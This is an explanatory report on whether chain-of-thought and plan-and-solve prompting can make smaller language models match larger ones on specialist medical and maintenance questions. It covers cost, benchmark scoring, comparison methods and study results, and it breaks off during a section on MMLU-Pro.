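# Can chain-of-thought and plan-and-solve prompting make smaller language models match larger ones on specialist questions?

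## What would it mean for a small model to match a larger one?

Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting means wording a request so that a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Plan-and-solve prompting is a variant in which the model first writes a plan and then works through it. Both require only an extra sentence or two in the request, with no training or new software. Since 2022, researchers have reported that such wording often raises the share of questions a model gets right. Some have also reported that with these prompts a small model can equal a larger one on questions from a specialist field such as medicine or machine maintenance. If that held in general, an organisation could avoid much of the expense of a large model by rewording its questions.

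### Size, cost and who runs the model

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes each token from the text so far, using numbers called parameters that are set during training. A model's size is its number of parameters, usually given in billions, so an "8B" model has eight billion. Larger models tend to hold more knowledge and answer more accurately, but they cost more to run.

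A larger model costs more to run because, for every token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter and reads every parameter from memory. Erdil (2025) sets out this arithmetic for the simplest case in *Inference economics of language models*. An 8B model that stores each parameter in two bytes needs roughly 16 billion operations and 16 gigabytes of reading per token, and a 70B model needs 140 billion operations and 140 gigabytes. A provider can share the reading among many users by handling their requests together, but it must still do the arithmetic for each user's token separately. Among the commercial offers that Erdil cites for Meta's Llama 3 models, the fastest for the 8B version ran at about 400 tokens a second for 20 cents per million tokens, and the fastest for the 70B version ran at about 150 tokens a second for 90 cents.

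Many recent models are harder to classify by size because they use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284B parameters but uses 13B at a time, so its memory needs depend on the larger number and its computation per token on the smaller. Studies also define "small" differently. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) compares pairs of models from the same provider on medical questions, and DeepSeek V4 Flash is the smaller of its pair because the other model has 1.6 trillion parameters. *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models* (Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula, 2026) reserves "small" for models of 4B or less and "large" for those of 27B or more. A claim that a small model matches a larger one is therefore hard to interpret unless it gives both sizes.

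Privacy, as well as price, is a reason to want a small model. Hospitals in the United States generally cannot let identifiable patient data leave their control, so, as Nananukul and Kejriwal point out, clinical teams can often use only a system that runs on the hospital's own premises. That requires an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, and it has to fit on the machines the hospital already owns. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula estimate that a 27B model takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which requires data-centre hardware. Compressed to roughly a third of that size, it fits on a single consumer graphics card. They also cite response time and poor network access as reasons to run models on site.

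Industrial companies have similar worries. Fu and Gabriel (2026), in *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*, describe an assistant for two gas power plants where site policy keeps engineering and operating data inside the plant and on-site computing power is limited. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (2026) warns that technicians may type factory layouts, production logs or passwords into an assistant while looking for a fault, which could lead to industrial espionage. Lin, Patel and Constantinides (2025), in *Fine-Tuned Thoughts*, give data protection, speed and lower computing needs as reasons for running small models locally in manufacturing.

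An organisation can also improve a small model at a specialist job by training it further on material from the field, or by connecting it to a store of documents that it searches before answering. Both require technical skill and infrastructure, and further training also requires suitable data. Prompting requires almost none of this, so a claim that prompting alone makes a small model match a larger one deserves a careful test.

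### Specialist questions and how to score them

Such tests mostly use domain question answering (domain QA), in which a model answers questions that require specialist knowledge, usually by choosing from a list of options. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. MedQA-USMLE, one of the best-known medical benchmarks, has 1,273 test questions from the US medical licensing examination. Each describes a patient and asks for a diagnosis or the next step in care, with four options. PubMedQA asks whether the abstract of a published study supports the study's hypothesis, with the options yes, no and maybe.

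*FailureSensorIQ* (Constantinides, Patel and colleagues, 2025) builds a benchmark for industrial maintenance from documents published by ISO, the international standards body. Tables in these documents mark which sensor readings change when a given machine fails in a given way. The researchers turned these tables into questions about ten kinds of equipment, from pumps to power transformers. Some questions name a failure and ask which sensor would reveal it, and others name a sensor and ask which failure it would reveal. Some ask for the most relevant option and others for the irrelevant one. In total, 2,667 questions have a single correct answer.

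The score is accuracy, the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. Differences in accuracy are in percentage points, so a rise from 40% to 50% is ten points, although it means 25% more correct answers.

Zero is the wrong place to start reading such a score, because a program that picks options at random will get some right. With *k* options it has a chance of 1/*k* on each question, so the expected score is 25% on a four-option test. The maintenance benchmark mixes question types: 487 questions have two options, 266 have three, 389 have four and 1,525 have five. Random picking would get about

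(487/2 + 266/3 + 389/4 + 1,525/5) ÷ 2,667 ≈ 27.5%

of them right. An accuracy of 40% on this benchmark is therefore a good deal weaker than it sounds. On the crude assumption that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options, 40% corresponds to knowing about 17% of the answers, and 50% to knowing about 31%.

Chance also affects comparisons between models. A different sample of similar questions would give slightly different scores, and the difference is likely to be larger when there are fewer questions. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula put the 95% margin at 1.2 points either way on a set of 7,663 medical questions and at 4.1 points on a set of 655. They say a smaller model has reached an "equivalence point" when its accuracy is within such a margin of the larger model's. This is a sensible convention, but it makes a match easier to find on a short test than on a long one.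 A real difference of three points would count as a match on the 655 questions but not on the 7,663.

### The same question asked two ways

Suppose a benchmark contained this invented question:

> A bearing in an electric water pump has begun to wear. Which reading is most likely to reveal it early?
> (A) supply voltage
> (B) vibration
> (C) humidity in the pump room
> (D) water level in the tank

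Under direct prompting, the tester adds something like "Give only the letter of the correct option", and a model that gets it right replies "B". Under zero-shot CoT prompting, the tester adds "Let's think step by step", a phrase Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. The reply might be: "A worn bearing no longer holds the shaft steady. An unsteady shaft shakes the pump casing. A vibration sensor picks up that shaking, so the answer is B." The tester scores only the final letter.

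"Zero-shot" means the prompt contains no worked examples. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used an earlier, few-shot form of the method, in which the prompt began with several solved problems that showed their reasoning, and the model continued in the same way.

A model's gain from CoT is its accuracy with the step-by-step prompt minus its accuracy with the direct prompt on the same questions. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) use the same definition in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, but warn that many models write out some reasoning even when told to give only the answer, so a "direct" score may already include part of the benefit.

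### Four meanings of "match"

Let A_S(p) and A_L(p) be the accuracies of the smaller and larger models with prompt p. Researchers who report that a small model has matched a larger one may be making any of four comparisons.

In a *crossed comparison*, the smaller model gets the reasoning prompt and the larger one does not:

crossed difference = A_L(direct) − A_S(CoT)

The *like-for-like gap* uses the same prompt for both:

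like-for-like gap = A_L(prompt) − A_S(prompt)

Zero means a match in both formulas, but the formulas can give very different results for the same pair of models. For example, CoT might raise a small model from 40% to 50% and a large one from 50% to 58%.

| | Direct prompting | CoT prompting | Gain from CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | 50% | 58% | 8 points |
| Smaller model | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
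| Like-for-like gap | 10 points | 8 points | |

The crossed difference is 50 − 50 = 0, a perfect tie. Yet the like-for-like gap has only fallen from 10 points to 8, so four-fifths of the original distance remains. The two measures differ by exactly the larger model's own gain:

crossed difference = like-for-like gap with CoT − larger model's gain from CoT

or, in the example, 0 = 8 − 8. The larger model's CoT score does not enter the crossed difference at all. Had the large model risen to 65% instead of 58%, the like-for-like gap would have widened to 15 points, and the crossed comparison would still show a tie. Only if CoT did nothing for the large model would the two measures agree.

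Giving a reasoning prompt to only one model can distort a comparison, and other parts of machine learning have the same problem. *There Is No Free Loop* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) studied a modification that passes each token through some of a model's layers twice. On mathematics problems, a 0.8B model with this modification scored 48%, against 44% for an otherwise identical model without it. The researchers then gave only the unmodified model a rule that ends its reasoning shortly before it runs out of space, so that it always writes an answer. This raised its score to 54%, above the modified model's 48%. When both models had the rule, the modified model led again, by 57.3% to 54.8%.

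Even the same prompt may suit one model better than another, which is a reason to compare *each model at its best prompt*. This comparison subtracts the smaller model's highest accuracy under any of the prompts tried from the larger model's highest. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) tested six models on seven benchmarks with five prompting methods. When they scored each model at its best prompt instead of the standard one, the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. The average gap between the top two models fell from 6 points to 3, but on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it grew from 0.6 points to 4.3.

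The method has its own weakness, because the best score depends more on luck as a tester tries more prompts on the same questions. Aali and colleagues partly guarded against this by using separate questions for automatic prompt tuning, but they still chose the best of the five methods by the final scores. The search also has to be equally thorough for both models. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) examined six embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for purposes such as search. One model rose from fifth place to third when it was given its best prompt and the other five kept their defaults.

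The remaining meaning is *equal accuracy at equal running cost*. A model that reasons in writing produces more tokens, which take money and time; Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula put a CoT answer at about three times the cost of a direct one. A buyer therefore needs to know whether the small model with its long replies is at least as accurate as anything else the same money would buy, including short replies from a larger model. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) combines cost and accuracy in a single figure, the expected cost of one attempt divided by the probability that the attempt is correct. This figure suits tasks where someone can check each attempt and try again. In an exam-style test, where nobody knows which attempt was right, reporting accuracy and cost side by side is safer.

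Researchers disagree about the result of this comparison. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) claims that, with long enough reasoning, models of 1B to 8B parameters often match models above 30B while using less computation. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) compared an 8B and a 70B Llama model on the same computing budget and reported a less favourable result for the small one.

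### The claim under test

The claim at issue comes from the maintenance benchmark. Constantinides and colleagues tried several reasoning prompts on Llama models of different sizes and wrote that step-by-step prompts let the smaller ones "match—or even outperform—larger models using direct prompting".

The last three words make this a crossed comparison. It shows whether a plant that already runs a large model with direct prompts could switch to a smaller one, prompted differently, without losing accuracy. It does not show which model would be more accurate for a plant choosing between them today, because that plant could give the reasoning prompt to either. Nor does it establish that written reasoning makes up for missing parameters. That would require the prompt to raise the smaller model's accuracy by more than it raises the larger one's, with the difference between the gains at least as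 large as the gap between the models under direct prompting. In the toy example, that gap was 10 points and the difference between the gains was 2.

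## How do step-by-step and plan-first prompts work?

A language model computes each token from the text before it, including what the model itself has already written. Under direct prompting, the model gives the letter of the answer without writing anything first. CoT prompting lets it write intermediate results, which become part of the input for everything that follows. If the model has written that two cans of three balls make six balls, it can use the six in the next sum. CoT and plan-and-solve prompts both work by changing what the model writes before its answer. They don't change its parameters, and they give it no new information unless they contain worked examples.

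### Worked examples in the prompt

Wei and colleagues got models to write such steps by putting worked examples in front of each test question. They wrote eight arithmetic problems with solutions for this purpose. In one, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three, and the question is how many he has now. An ordinary few-shot prompt would give only the answer, 11. The CoT version first shows that the cans hold six balls, then adds five and six before giving the answer.

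On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, these examples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B from 17.9% to 56.9%. Wei and colleagues tested two variations to find out why. In one, the model wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning, which gave it extra tokens to compute but no intermediate results. In the other, the reasoning came after the answer. Both scored about the same as prompts without any reasoning, so the gain depended on the content of the steps and on their coming before the answer. The second variation also tested whether CoT merely helps a model recall what it knows. School arithmetic requires very little specialist knowledge, so the result does not rule out such an effect in medicine or maintenance.

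Models with far fewer than 100 billion parameters did not benefit from step-by-step prompting. They wrote fluent but illogical steps, and some scored lower than they had without the prompting. These were 2022 models, and small models have improved a great deal since.

### One sentence in place of the examples

Worked examples take effort to write, and they have to suit the test. Kojima and colleagues tried different examples on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 88.2% with arithmetic examples in the prompt, but only 27.0% with examples from a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

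Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting replaces the worked examples with a trigger sentence, "Let's think step by step", and queries the model twice. In the first call, the tester writes the question and begins the answer with the trigger. The model then writes a series of steps because that is the most likely continuation. In the second call, the tester sends back the question, the trigger and the model's reasoning, and adds "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is". The model completes the sentence, and a program takes the first capital letter as the answer. Few-shot prompts don't need the second call because their worked examples show the model how to finish.

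Testers now often ask for the reasoning and the answer in one call. For example, the medical prompt in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) asks the model to think step by step and then answer with a single letter.

On MultiArith, text-davinci-002 solved 17.7% of the problems without the trigger and 78.7% with it. On GSM8K, its accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. Prompts with eight worked examples scored higher, at 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K. Kojima and colleagues also compared 16 trigger sentences on MultiArith, and the standard one scored highest. Shortening it to "Let's think" lowered accuracy by 21 points. "Let's think like a detective step by step" scored 70.3%, and "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5%, slightly below the score with no trigger.

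On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the trigger lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%. One question was where a well-used toy car is likely to be. The model wrote that a toy car is likely to be in a child's room and that a child's room is likely to be in a house, so it answered "house". Each step was reasonable, but the correct answer was "child's room", which the model had chosen under direct prompting.

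### Planning before solving

Plan-and-solve prompting began with a study of the errors models still made with zero-shot CoT. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, gave 100 GSM8K problems to text-davinci-003, a 175B OpenAI model. It got 46 wrong, and they attributed 7 of these to calculation errors, 12 to a missing step and 27 to misunderstanding the problem.

Their first prompt, PS, is meant to prevent missing steps. It replaces the usual trigger with "Let's first understand the problem and devise a plan to solve the problem", followed by an instruction to carry out the plan step by step. A model that has listed the subtasks should be less likely to skip one. The model writes the plan and the solution in the same reply, and a second call extracts the answer as before.

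The longer prompt, PS+, keeps the plan and adds more instructions:

- "extract relevant variables and their corresponding numerals" is there so that the model does not overlook a quantity in the question, which could make it skip the step that uses it;
- "calculate intermediate variables" is meant to make it write out the results that later steps depend on;
- a reminder to pay attention to correct calculation and common sense is aimed at slips in arithmetic.

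Wang and colleagues tested the prompts on ten benchmarks. Six were arithmetic, two tested everyday knowledge and two were puzzles with letters and coins. The accuracies of text-davinci-003, in per cent, were:

| Benchmark | Zero-shot CoT | PS | PS+ | Few-shot CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six arithmetic sets | 70.4 | 72.9 | 76.7 | 77.6 |
| of which GSM8K | 56.4 | 58.2 | 59.3 | 58.4 |
| of which AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) | 38.9 | 42.5 | 46.0 | 48.4 |
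| CommonsenseQA | 65.2 | – | 71.9 | 78.3 |
| StrategyQA (yes/no questions) | 63.8 | – | 65.4 | 71.2 |
| Last letters of names | 64.8 | – | 75.2 | 70.6 |
| Coin flips | 96.8 | – | 99.6 | 100.0 |

PS+ beat zero-shot CoT on every benchmark and came close to few-shot CoT in arithmetic without any examples. On GSM8K, it kept a lead of about three points over zero-shot CoT when both used self-consistency, which means sampling several replies (here ten) and taking the most common answer. Self-consistency added 14 to 15 points to either prompt, far more than the plan did.

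The plan seems to have helped. A prompt that asked the model to extract the variables and then solve the problem, without a plan, scored only 50.5% on GSM8K, below the standard trigger. But the researchers also tried several wordings of PS+ on the test questions. On AQuA, three very similar versions scored 42.9%, 43.7% and 46.0%, and the main results give the highest. AQuA has 254 questions, so the gap between the lowest and highest scores is about eight questions. They used only the standard wording for zero-shot CoT, so the comparison somewhat favours PS+.

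The same 100 GSM8K problems show which errors the new prompts removed:

| Prompt | Calculation | Missing step | Misunderstanding | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CoT | 7 | 12 | 27 | 46 |
| PS | 7 | 10 | 26 | 43 |
| PS+ | 5 | 7 | 27 | 39 |

Under PS+, missing steps fell from 12 to 7, as intended. Misunderstandings, the largest group, did not fall, and Wang and colleagues name them as an unsolved problem. The counts are small, and the sample somewhat overstates the advantage of PS+ over zero-shot CoT, which is seven points in the sample but 2.9 points on the full set of 1,319 questions.

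In a separate check of 100 replies to the PS prompt, 90 contained a plan, so text-davinci-003 usually did what the prompt asked. The study reported results for only one large model, so it can't show whether an 8B model would have done the same. None of its ten benchmarks required specialist knowledge. The paper is good evidence that planning helped a 175B model from 2022 with arithmetic, but it doesn't show whether planning helps a small model answer specialist questions in fields such as engineering or medicine.

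### A specialist question under three prompts

An invented medical question shows what a plan might contribute outside arithmetic:

> A woman with a simple bladder infection takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. She is allergic to penicillin, and her kidneys are healthy. Which antibiotic is the best choice?
> (A) amoxicillin
> (B) trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole
> (C) nitrofurantoin
> (D) ampicillin

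Amoxicillin and ampicillin are both penicillins, so the allergy rules them out. Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole can strengthen the effect of warfarin enough to cause dangerous bleeding. That leaves nitrofurantoin, option C.

In **direct prompting**, the tester asks for just the letter. A model might reply "B", because trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is a common treatment for bladder infections. The reply doesn't show whether the model took the allergy or the warfarin into account.

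For **zero-shot CoT**, the tester adds the standard trigger. The model might write: "She is allergic to penicillin. Amoxicillin and ampicillin are penicillins, so she cannot take them. Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is a common treatment for bladder infections, so the answer is B." Everything before the conclusion is true, but the model stopped at the first plausible option without checking whether it interacts with warfarin. Wang and colleagues call this kind of error a missing step.

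**Plan-and-solve.** When the tester uses the PS trigger, the model might write: "Plan: list everything about the patient that could rule out a drug, check each option against the list, and choose what is left. The list is the penicillin allergy and the warfarin. Amoxicillin and ampicillin fail because of the allergy. Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole strengthens warfarin. The answer is C." The model rejects trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an attractive option, because the plan had already put warfarin on the list.

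Now suppose the model never learned that trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole interacts with warfarin. It can write the same plan and follow it, but it finds nothing wrong with option B, so two options remain and it has to guess between them. The extra instructions in PS+ do not help either, since the question has no quantities to extract and nothing to calculate.

A model may also have learned about the interaction but not use it when it answers directly. Written steps may help such a model even without a plan, because once both drug names are in the text, the model is more likely to continue with a sentence about their interaction.

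Reasoning prompts can therefore make up for steps a small model skips and facts it fails to use, but not for facts it lacks. Larger models tend to hold more facts, so prompts that only ask for reasoning should not be able to close the whole gap on specialist questions. The GSM8K error counts don't measure how much of the gap would remain, because those problems require almost no specialist facts.

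### Planning prompts on other tasks and models

In *A comparison of chain-of-thought reasoning strategies across datasets and models*, Hebenstreit et al. (2024) compared ten prompts on six models and six question-answering benchmarks, including two medical ones, MedQA and MedMCQA. Their "Plan" prompt asked the model to think step by step, describe in detail its plan for reaching the right answer, and then answer.

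The researchers scored the replies with Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement with the answer key that is 0 for random picking and 1 for a perfect score. Alpha can be compared across benchmarks with different numbers of answer options. Flan-T5-XXL, an 11B open-weight model from Google, averaged 22% accuracy on MedQA across the ten prompts, but its alpha was only 0.02, close to the level of random picking.

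| | Direct | "Let's think step by step" | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models and benchmarks | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| MedQA, all models | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| MedMCQA, all models | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4, all benchmarks | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Flan-T5-XXL, all benchmarks | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Command-XL, all benchmarks | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

On average, the three prompts performed about equally well. The differences on the medical benchmarks are small and point in different directions. GPT-4 gained from both reasoning prompts, while Flan-T5-XXL did slightly worse with them. Command-XL, which Hebenstreit et al. describe as a smaller model, scored highest with the plan-first prompt. But the study used only 33 questions from each benchmark, and most scores for single models have a margin of about ±0.08, so even Command-XL's apparent gain could be due to chance. The study doesn't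 support the idea that planning helps with medical questions in particular, though it was too small to detect a modest benefit.

Any advantage of planning prompts should show in tasks that consist of planning. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) used problems in which a model must list a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, and each action is allowed only under certain conditions. Of 40 solvable problems, GPT-4o solved 57.5% with direct prompting, 77.5% with CoT and 75.0% with plan-and-solve. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 45.0%, 62.5% and 65.0%. CoT and plan-and-solve were one problem apart on each model. Neither prompt helped Flash-Lite, a cheaper Google model. With every prompt, about half of the plans included an action whose conditions did not hold, much as a model without the warfarin fact would approve the wrong drug. Such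 plans made up 89% of the failures.

*DETAIL Matters* (Kim, 2025) found that plan-and-solve consistently scored two to three points below chain-of-thought on GPT-4 and o3-mini. That result deserves little weight, since GPT-4 wrote the 30 tasks and GPT-3.5 graded the answers.

There is less evidence on small open-weight models, but it supports the same conclusion. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested four zero-shot triggers on Llama 3.1 8B across seven benchmarks, including the standard sentence and one from the plan-and-solve paper. Scores varied very little on average, and no trigger was consistently ahead. In other experiments, they found that CoT helps mainly with carrying out the steps of a mathematical or logical problem, and less with planning them. That may be why explicitly asking for a plan adds so little.

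Some newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, whatever the prompt. *Focused Chain-of-Thought* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) compared a PS+ prompt with zero-shot CoT on four such Qwen3 models, with 0.6B, 4B, 14B and 32B parameters. On the three main mathematics benchmarks, the two prompts scored within two points of each other at every size. The replies were also about equally long, which suggests that the request for a plan hardly changed what the models did. However, a problem counted as solved if any of five attempts was right, which can hide differences in how reliably a model succeeds.

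*ReasonLab* (Preet, Lin and Patel, 2026) is the broadest comparison. It tested eight prompts on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, including MedQA and the maintenance benchmark, which Lin and Patel had also worked on, and scored every reply by the same procedure. The planning prompt asked the model to gather information, devise a plan and answer step by step. Eight of the models, including Granite 3.3 8B and Llama 3.2 11B, ran without built-in reasoning. Their average accuracy was 48.27% with direct prompting, 52.68% with CoT and 52.88% with plan-and-solve. Asking for reasoning raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, and also asking for a plan added 0.2, too little to distinguish from chance.

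Another four models, including Qwen3-8B, ran with built-in reasoning switched on. They averaged 70.84% with direct prompting, 70.69% with CoT and 70.32% with plan-and-solve, so the choice of prompt hardly matters for a model that already reasons before it answers. Models without built-in reasoning get nearly all of the benefit from the simple CoT trigger. But these averages mix models of very different sizes, so they do not show whether the 8B and 11B models gained more from the prompts than the larger ones did.

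## Which questions and which models gain from written steps?

The average gain from CoT in *ReasonLab* was 4.4 points, but most of the evidence points to large gains on some kinds of questions and very small ones on others. Written steps help most when a model has to calculate an answer in stages, and much less when the answer depends on a fact that the model either knows or doesn't. Specialist questions can require both calculation and factual knowledge, so the expected gain depends on the mix.

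### Calculating an answer in stages

A language model is a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one below. The model runs through the whole stack once for every token. Qwen2.5 7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, has 28 layers, so it can perform at most 28 processing stages in a row before it has to write something. Under direct prompting, the whole calculation has to fit into little more than those 28 stages. When the model writes down an intermediate result, it gets another 28 stages for the next token and can build on that result.

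Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested whether this limit matters in practice. The starting point was a 2024 theorem by Chen and colleagues about transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They proved that a transformer with L layers cannot apply L functions in sequence, each to the result of the last, whenever

H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

Here n is the length of the prompt in tokens. The left side measures how much information a layer can pass on for each token. It is the product of the number of attention heads (H), which fetch information from earlier tokens, the size of each head (d) and the number of bits per value (p). For the models in the study, the theorem applies only to prompts longer than 10^(10^34) tokens. It gives a reason to expect a limit, but only measurements can show whether that limit affects questions of ordinary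 length.

Kurtulush therefore counted the calculations in the reference solution of each GSM8K problem and compared accuracy with and without written steps. The direct prompt allowed at most 32 tokens, too few for a worked solution. The results for Qwen2.5 32B, in per cent, were:

| Calculations needed | Problems | Direct | CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 54.2 | 97.9 |
| 2–3 | 444 | 53.8 | 94.8 |
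| 4–6 | 294 | 18.0 | 91.5 |
| 7 or more | 14 | 7.1 | 92.9 |

Accuracy without written steps fell sharply once a problem needed more than three calculations, but with them it stayed above 90%. Although the last group is tiny, the same model showed a similar pattern on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Its direct accuracy fell from 45.5% on the shortest problems to 15.4% on the longest, while its CoT accuracy stayed between 82% and 89%. Memorised answers don't explain the difference, because CoT still raised accuracy by 60 to 65 points on GSM-Symbolic, a version of GSM8K with new names and numbers.

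*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports results for 25 open-weight models on an artificial task with known intermediate steps. None of the models with up to 14B parameters did better than chance without writing out the steps.

### Recalling a fact

The bladder infection question requires hardly any calculation, but the model must have stored the warfarin interaction and be able to recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured storage and recall separately, using 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the original passage up to where the fact appears and checked whether it could supply the rest. To test recall, they asked about the fact without the passage, in two wordings and in both directions. For example, they might ask where a band played its first gig, and which band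 played its first gig at that club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, yet they could not recall 25–33% without reasoning first. Reasoning let models recall 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. Larger models mainly stored more facts and did not necessarily recall them more easily. Written steps can therefore help a model recall facts it has stored, but they can't make up for facts it lacks, as in the warfarin example.

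As a partial exception, a model can sometimes infer a missing fact from others. A model that has never read which sensor reveals a worn pump bearing may still work out that an unsteady shaft will shake the casing, so a vibration sensor would detect it. Calderon and colleagues found that, after reasoning, models correctly gave some facts they had apparently not stored. Such cases were less common, and the researchers warn that relying on them may encourage invented answers.

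The reason writing helps a model recall a single fact is less obvious, because there is nothing to work out. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two reasons in experiments with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first is that the extra computation helps by itself. They replaced the model's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think", repeated to the same length, and this meaningless text raised accuracy on a set of hard factual questions from 20.6% to 26.2%. The rows of dots that Wei and colleagues tried in 2022 had no such effect, perhaps because their models had no training in long reasoning.

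The other reason is that stating related facts helps the model recall the right one. When the researchers asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name without reasoning and the correct one after listing the kings in order. They then collected the related facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and added the rest to the question. This raised accuracy even with reasoning switched off.

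A false fact can lead to a wrong answer in the same way. On the same set of questions, 41.4% of replies were correct when every fact in the reasoning was true, but only 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of this gap arises because hard questions lead to more false facts and more wrong answers. A smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared replies to the same question. Small models know less and may be more prone to this error, but the study doesn't show whether they are, because its only open-weight model had 32B parameters.

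A prompt can improve recall even in a model with built-in reasoning. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four such models on general-knowledge questions with and without an instruction to think step by step. The instruction was unnecessary for mathematics but helped with recall, apparently because the models had been trained to reason about problems but not to search their memory.

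Most of these experiments asked for answers in the model's own words. Multiple-choice tests make recall easier because the correct answer is already in the prompt. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, models had more trouble with reversed questions than with direct ones, but the difference disappeared when the questions were multiple-choice. Domain QA is usually multiple-choice, so CoT probably improves recall less there than the 40–65% figure suggests.

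### Gains by type of question

In 2024, Sprague and colleagues reviewed the research literature and found that CoT helped more with calculation than with knowledge. From 4,642 conference papers, they identified 110 that compared CoT with direct prompting, which gave them 1,218 comparisons. The average gain from CoT was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as tracking coin flips), 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks together, average accuracy was 56.8% with CoT and 56.1% without it.

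Their own experiments, with 14 models and 20 benchmarks, showed the same pattern. The largest gains were 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, while scores on tests of everyday knowledge and reading comprehension hardly changed. The most informative benchmark was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law, because it mixes calculation with factual knowledge. The researchers separated out the questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's reply, as a rough sign of calculation. These questions accounted for up to 95% of the total gain from CoT.

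Where CoT helped with mathematics, Sprague and colleagues usually got more accurate answers by having models write a short program and running it on a computer than by having the models work through the steps themselves.

Some questions without an equals sign also gain from written steps. Of the 14 models, 10 made a statistically significant gain on StrategyQA, whose yes/no questions require combining several facts, and 6 did on MuSR, which includes murder mysteries to be solved from a long story. These exceptions matter for specialist questions because a diagnosis can also depend on combining facts. Such gains are not reliable, however. Ariel and colleagues found a median gain of only 0.7 points on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages.

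Kurtulush's study adds a direct comparison of model sizes. It used Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, with 800 questions from each of four benchmarks for every model and prompt. CoT raised accuracy by about 60 points on average on both GSM8K and MATH. On MMLU and ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the gains ranged from 0 to 4.6 points. The two Qwen models show what this means for the like-for-like gap (accuracies in per cent, gaps in points):

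| | 7B direct | 7B CoT | 32B direct | 32B CoT | Gap, direct | Gap, CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1 | 91.1 | 39.9 | 93.8 | 16.8 | 2.7 |
| MATH | 16.8 | 84.3 | 31.9 | 87.3 | 15.1 | 3.0 |
| MMLU | 74.1 | 78.7 | 82.0 | 84.4 | 7.9 | 5.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.5 | 90.5 | 94.5 | 95.2 | 4.0 | 4.7 |

In mathematics, written steps removed at least four-fifths of the gap between the 7B and the 32B model. On MMLU the gap shrank by 2.2 points, which could be chance, and on ARC-Challenge it did not shrink. Comparing the 7B model with CoT to the 32B model with direct prompting exaggerates the contrast between mathematics and the other benchmarks. In that comparison, the 7B model leads by 51 points on GSM8K but still trails by 3.3 points on MMLU.

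The small gains warrant caution. The models already answered 82–95% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly without CoT, which left little room for improvement. Some models may have seen the questions in training, as Kurtulush acknowledges. The study also took its 800 questions in sequence instead of at random, so the MMLU sample may not represent all 57 subjects evenly.

### Large gains on MMLU-Pro

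Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, report far larger gains on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with more answer options. They worked in two stages. One model wrote out its reasoning for each question, and then a model read this reasoning and chose the answer. Sometimes the same model did both jobs and sometimes two different models did. The researchers could alter the text in between. In one of their eight set-ups, with 1,500 questions, they obtained these accuracies:

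| What the answering model read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question only | 49.9% |
| Question and reasoning, all words in random order | 69.6% |
| Question and reasoning, three-word blocks in random order | 78.3% |
| Question and reasoning, sentences in random order | 83.5% |
| Question and full reasoning | 84.2% |

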